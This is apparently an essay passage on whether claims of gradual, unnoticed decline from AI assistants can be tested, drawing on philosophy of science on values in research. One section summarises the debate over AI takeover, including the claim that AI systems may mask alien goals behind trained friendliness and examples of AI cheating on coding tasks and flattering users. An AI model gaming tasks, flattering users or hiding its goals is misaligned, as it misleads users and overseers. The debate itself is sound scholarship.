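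Some of this work is urgent because people who don't use AI may become hard to find. In February 2026, 51% of US adults said they didn't use chatbots, and 20% of those thought it at least somewhat likely that they would within a year. Non-users are an imperfect comparison group because they are older on average, and include roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over. But researchers can still interview young and middle-aged non-users about how they make decisions. If researchers wait until nearly everyone has an assistant, they will have to rely on people's memories of how they made decisions without one.

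## Whether a disputed standard makes the claim untestable

Good records could show how much a country has changed and whether its people noticed. A sceptic might still object that nobody can test a claim of unnoticed decline, because a believer can interpret any record to fit it.

### How a believer can explain away any result

Suppose a writer says that the invented country is declining but never gives a standard. Whatever happens next, she has an explanation ready.

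| | People complain | Nobody complains |
|---|---|---|
| More people use AI assistants | They can feel their independence going | They have forgotten what independence was like |
| Fewer people use AI assistants | They miss having good advice | They no longer expect good advice |

Since she would count all four outcomes as decline, none of them tells us anything.

One of her two mistakes is to choose the standard after seeing the results. If she has ten possible measures, and each is equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, at least one will fall in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. If she names one measure beforehand, she has only an even chance of being right by luck, and less if she also predicts how far it will fall.

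Her other mistake is to treat both complaint and silence as evidence of decline. Before she looks, her estimate should equal the average of what she would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose she thinks a decline is 50% likely and expects silence with a probability of 80%. If silence would raise her estimate to 60%, complaints would have to lower it to 10%:

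0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

If both results would raise her estimate, she should have started with a higher one.

### The complaint about stories of AI doom

Similar objections have come up in the debate about sudden AI takeover. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They criticize the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if developers keep using anything like today's training methods, AI systems will end up with alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

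Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, and ask instead for predictions about the AI systems that come before it. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about the final systems.

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain away an AI system's friendly behaviour by saying that its developers trained it to sound kind, so its kindness reveals little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of AI misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do these things too, so the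 cases fit humanlike goals at least as well as alien ones.

Their essay does not discuss the gradual disempowerment thesis, whose supporters can more easily meet the demand for early predictions. A sudden takeover might come without warning, but if people lose influence step by step, researchers should be able to detect some of the steps. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed metrics for this, but they don't say how far any metric will move or by when, and they leave it to future research to find the thresholds at which the loss becomes critical. The thesis is testable in principle, but they haven't stated it in a form that a particular result could refute.

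The cookie objection applies almost unchanged to anyone who says that contented users have merely adapted. But researchers can test that claim by offering contented users a real alternative, just as a suspicious coworker could send a cookie to a laboratory. In both cases, the suspicion is reasonable if the person who holds it will accept the result.

Barnett and colleagues need a standard for their own position too. They expect AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Such correction works for faults that people recognise, like a chatbot ignoring its instructions, but someone who fears an unnoticed decline doubts that people will recognise the problem at all. Unless Barnett and colleagues say what would count as society failing to correct itself, their optimism is as hard to refute as the pessimism they criticise.

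### Measuring without an outside reference point

Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many social systems "we lack external reference points" to measure how well aligned they are. We can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, because we know the temperature of the ice independently. To check how well an economy satisfies people, we would need evidence of what they want that is independent of the economy. Most of our evidence comes from what people buy, how they vote and what they say they like, but the economy, the state and culture influence all three.

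A disputed standard makes it hard to give a society an absolute score, but it is less of an obstacle to tracking change. If a bathroom scale always reads 2 kg too high, it will still show correctly that someone has lost 5 kg. But if its error grew from 2 kg to 7 kg over the same period, it would show no change. Researchers should therefore keep to one written standard when AI may be changing what people want.

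Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how changes in one system affect another, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, and studying past technological transitions for similar patterns. This would give researchers more predictions to check, though not the missing reference point. For example, they could check whether industries that automate faster also gain more influence over the laws that govern them.

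### Inflation, health and other mixed claims

Statisticians regularly measure things they can't define without a value judgement. Suppose rents rise by 10% in a year and all other prices stay the same. A poor household spends £1,000 a month, including £600 on rent, so its costs rise by 6%. A rich household spends £9,000, including £1,800 on rent, so its costs rise by 2%. Inflation across the two households is 2.4% if statisticians count every pound equally and 4% if they count every household equally.

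More price data would not settle which of the two inflation figures to publish, because the choice depends on how much each household should count. Yet hardly anyone calls claims about inflation untestable. If the two figures fell on either side of 3%, an economist's forecast of a rate below 3% would be correct by only one of them, and we could check it once she said which measure she meant.

Whether health has declined also depends on the definition used. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition covers complete physical, mental and social well-being as well as the absence of disease. If AI assistants helped people detect illnesses earlier but left them lonelier, people's health might be worse by this definition and better by one limited to disease.

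In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls statements of this kind mixed claims, meaning empirical hypotheses in which a value judgement helps define at least one variable. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because researchers must decide what well-being is before they can measure it. "AI assistants weaken practical reason" is mixed too. "People with AI assistants phone their relatives less" is not, because we can count calls without deciding whether they are good.

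Alexandrova, a philosopher of science, wants to keep mixed claims in science but sees two dangers. Researchers may impose a view of the good life that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may not notice that they have made a value judgement. She recalls a UK Treasury economist insisting that cost-benefit analysis is simply "what evaluation means". She proposes three rules:

1. **State the value judgement**, and acknowledge that there are alternatives.
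2. **Check whether the disagreement matters.** Some results hold whichever view of well-being is right. Others don't. A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.
3. **If it does matter, consult the people concerned.** They should include researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of those whom the results will affect.

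As an example of consultation, she describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public "What matters to you?" between 2010 and 2012. It settled on a measure that combines people's own reports, such as life satisfaction, with facts such as life expectancy.

In the invented country, the disagreement does matter, because the same five capability scores showed a slight improvement with equal weights and a decline with unequal ones. Researchers would have to ask people how to weight the capabilities, preferably in year zero as well as year fifteen, because by year fifteen the assistants may have influenced the answers.

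### The case for conditional claims

An older approach to values in social science, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, separates characterising judgements, which concern how far something fits a description, from appraising judgements, which approve or disapprove of it. A vet who finds that a dog is anaemic makes a characterising judgement. If she adds that this is a bad condition to be in, she makes an appraising one. Researchers can likewise report that practical reason fell from 66 to 56 on a published scale without saying that the country is worse off.

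We can apply Nagel's distinction by rewriting a mixed claim as a conditional, such as "If well-being means life satisfaction, long commutes reduce it". Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the definition. The public disagrees about the definition, and researchers can't test every one, since some traditions equate well-being with knowledge of God.

She thinks leaving the choice to philosophers or politicians would waste what researchers have learned about values from their work. Psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans. She adds that value judgements come up throughout a study, not only at the start.

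In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends the conditional form. If researchers repeat the definition in their conclusions, readers can see the value judgement and need not accept it. Philosophers and politicians can also ask researchers for advice before choosing a definition. Researchers could also report how many people in a community accept each definition.

Peters has the better argument about claims of decline, because a conditional claim can make clear what would refute it, unlike "society is getting worse." But Alexandrova is right that the choice of standard matters. If a country gets worse when people post fewer letters, then many countries have declined since email arrived. That claim is easy to test, but hardly anyone would care about the result. Journalists may also drop the "if" and report only that the country has declined. It makes sense to use Alexandrova's rules to find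 a standard worth using, and then conditionals to test the claim.

### Giving the evidence a fair chance

Researchers who care about the result can still run a fair test. Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that values may guide a study as long as they don't predetermine its conclusion. The evidence must have a fair chance of going against the hypothesis.

Anderson's example is research on divorce. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein started from the view that divorce is a trauma and a loss, and concluded that it scars children for life. Anderson accepts that a researcher may start from that view, but criticises Wallerstein for drawing her sample from psychological clinics, where people who coped well were unlikely to appear.

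A feminist team led by Abigail Stewart found its families through court records and treated divorce as both a loss and an opportunity for growth. In the study, 70% of the women said their personalities had improved since the divorce. The team also found, to its dismay, that some children seemed to suffer from their fathers' regular visits, and traced this to parents who were still fighting. The researchers then decided to examine their welcome results just as hard. They had found that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time, but when they looked again, they found that mothers who had stayed at home before the divorce did worse if they took a job afterwards.

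Researchers studying the AI assistants could repeat Wallerstein's error by recruiting from a support group for heavy users, or make the opposite error by recruiting satisfied subscribers. Their choice of words also matters because, as Anderson points out, "loss" directs attention to what people had in the past. A team that sets out to measure "erosion" may record the conversations people stopped having and never ask about the new things they can do.

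### Three claims that evidence could refute

A testable claim of decline has this form: by standard S, quantity Q will fall at least a stated amount below baseline B by a stated date. Suppose a critic in the invented country writes three such claims in year fifteen, using measures researchers there already have. The numbers are invented.

| Standard: the country is worse if | Baseline in year fifteen | Prediction for year twenty-five | Result that would refute it |
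|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer adults talk serious decisions over with someone | 50% | 40% or less | 45% or more |
| People's own leanings make less difference to whether they take a job | 30 points | 15 points or less | 25 points or more |
| Users over 40 recover less of their lost practical reason after six months without an assistant | 70% | 40% or less | 60% or more |

The gap between each prediction and the result that would refute it allows for chance. If the true share of adults who talk decisions over had fallen to 40%, a random survey of 1,000 people would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding 45% or more. A finding of 42% would be inconclusive, and researchers would need a larger survey.

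The critic should also say beforehand how many of her three predictions have to come true. If each has a 30% chance of coming true by luck, independently of the others, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will, but less than a 3% chance that all three will. Without a rule, she could point to whichever one succeeded and say it was the important one all along.

If she also blames AI, she needs another prediction. She might say that the share of people who talk decisions over will fall at least twice as far in the districts where assistant use grew most as in those where it grew least. If the share fell equally everywhere, something other than the assistants probably caused the decline.

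She could test whether the decline is unnoticed by predicting that most adults will estimate the fall at less than half its real size. If most of them estimate it correctly, she is wrong that it went unnoticed, even if nobody complains. With this test, the absence of complaints no longer counts as evidence that the country has declined.

### What would remain untested

Even if all three predictions came true, people could still disagree about which standard to use, because someone who thinks adults should decide alone could call the change progress.

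Anderson would accept some evidence for or against the standard, since she argues that emotional experience can teach us something about what is worth wanting. In one of her examples, a woman goes into politics eager for power and achievement, finds the fundraising compromising and her victories hollow, and learns that the career is worth less to her than she thought. People who stop confiding in friends might find that they have lost something they need, or that they hardly miss it. This evidence is weaker when an assistant has also influenced how they feel, and no single result can refute a standard as clearly as 45% refutes the forecast about conversations.

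Predictions about a point of no return are hard to test for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. Suppose the critic says the invented country will pass this point by year thirty. If people regain their influence in year forty, she was wrong. If they don't, she can say they are unable to, and her opponents can say they haven't seriously tried. Only a determined attempt that failed would support her prediction, and by then it would be too late to prevent the loss.

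Smaller trials provide indirect evidence. If volunteers recover less of their practical reason each time researchers repeat the six-month trial, going back is probably getting harder. But a small trial cannot show how hard going back would be for a whole country.

That doesn't make the prediction false or safe to ignore. Nobody has tested what a full-scale nuclear war would do, but we don't conclude that it would be harmless. How seriously we take a warning about a point of no return should depend partly on how well the same theory has predicted things we can check.

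### Problems of values and problems of history

Some of the difficulties in testing the claim have nothing to do with values. Suppose a minister predicts that a school reform will raise adults' wages in thirty years. Nearly everyone agrees that higher wages are better, but the result will take decades, there is only one country to observe, and many other things will affect wages. The critic of AI assistants faces all of these problems as well as a disputed standard.

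One way to tell a dispute about values from a lack of evidence is to ask whether two people would still disagree if they had every figure they wanted, including figures for what would have happened without AI. If they would, the dispute is about values.

Anderson's account of the divorce research contains both kinds. She says that comparing divorced families with married ones is like comparing the health of people inside and outside a hospital. The marriages were usually in trouble before the divorce, just as the patients were ill before they arrived. Researchers would have this problem whatever they thought of divorce, but deciding to look only for harm is also a value judgement about which effects matter.

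| Difficulty | Source | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about whether the change is a loss | Values | Public consultation, and results by several standards |
| AI changes the standard people use | Values | Writing the standard down in advance |
| The change takes decades | History | Predictions for earlier dates |
| There is only one country to observe | History | Comparing districts that adopted AI at different times |
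| Other things changed as well | History | Experiments that assign people to different advisers at random |

Predictions for earlier dates would also meet Barnett and colleagues' demand. If the critic predicts that the share of adults who talk decisions over will fall steadily from 50% to 40% by year twenty-five, it should be about 45% in year twenty. If it is still 50% then, she should be less confident, though the fall may still come later. If it is 44%, her opponents should take the forecast more seriously, even if they still think people are better off deciding alone.
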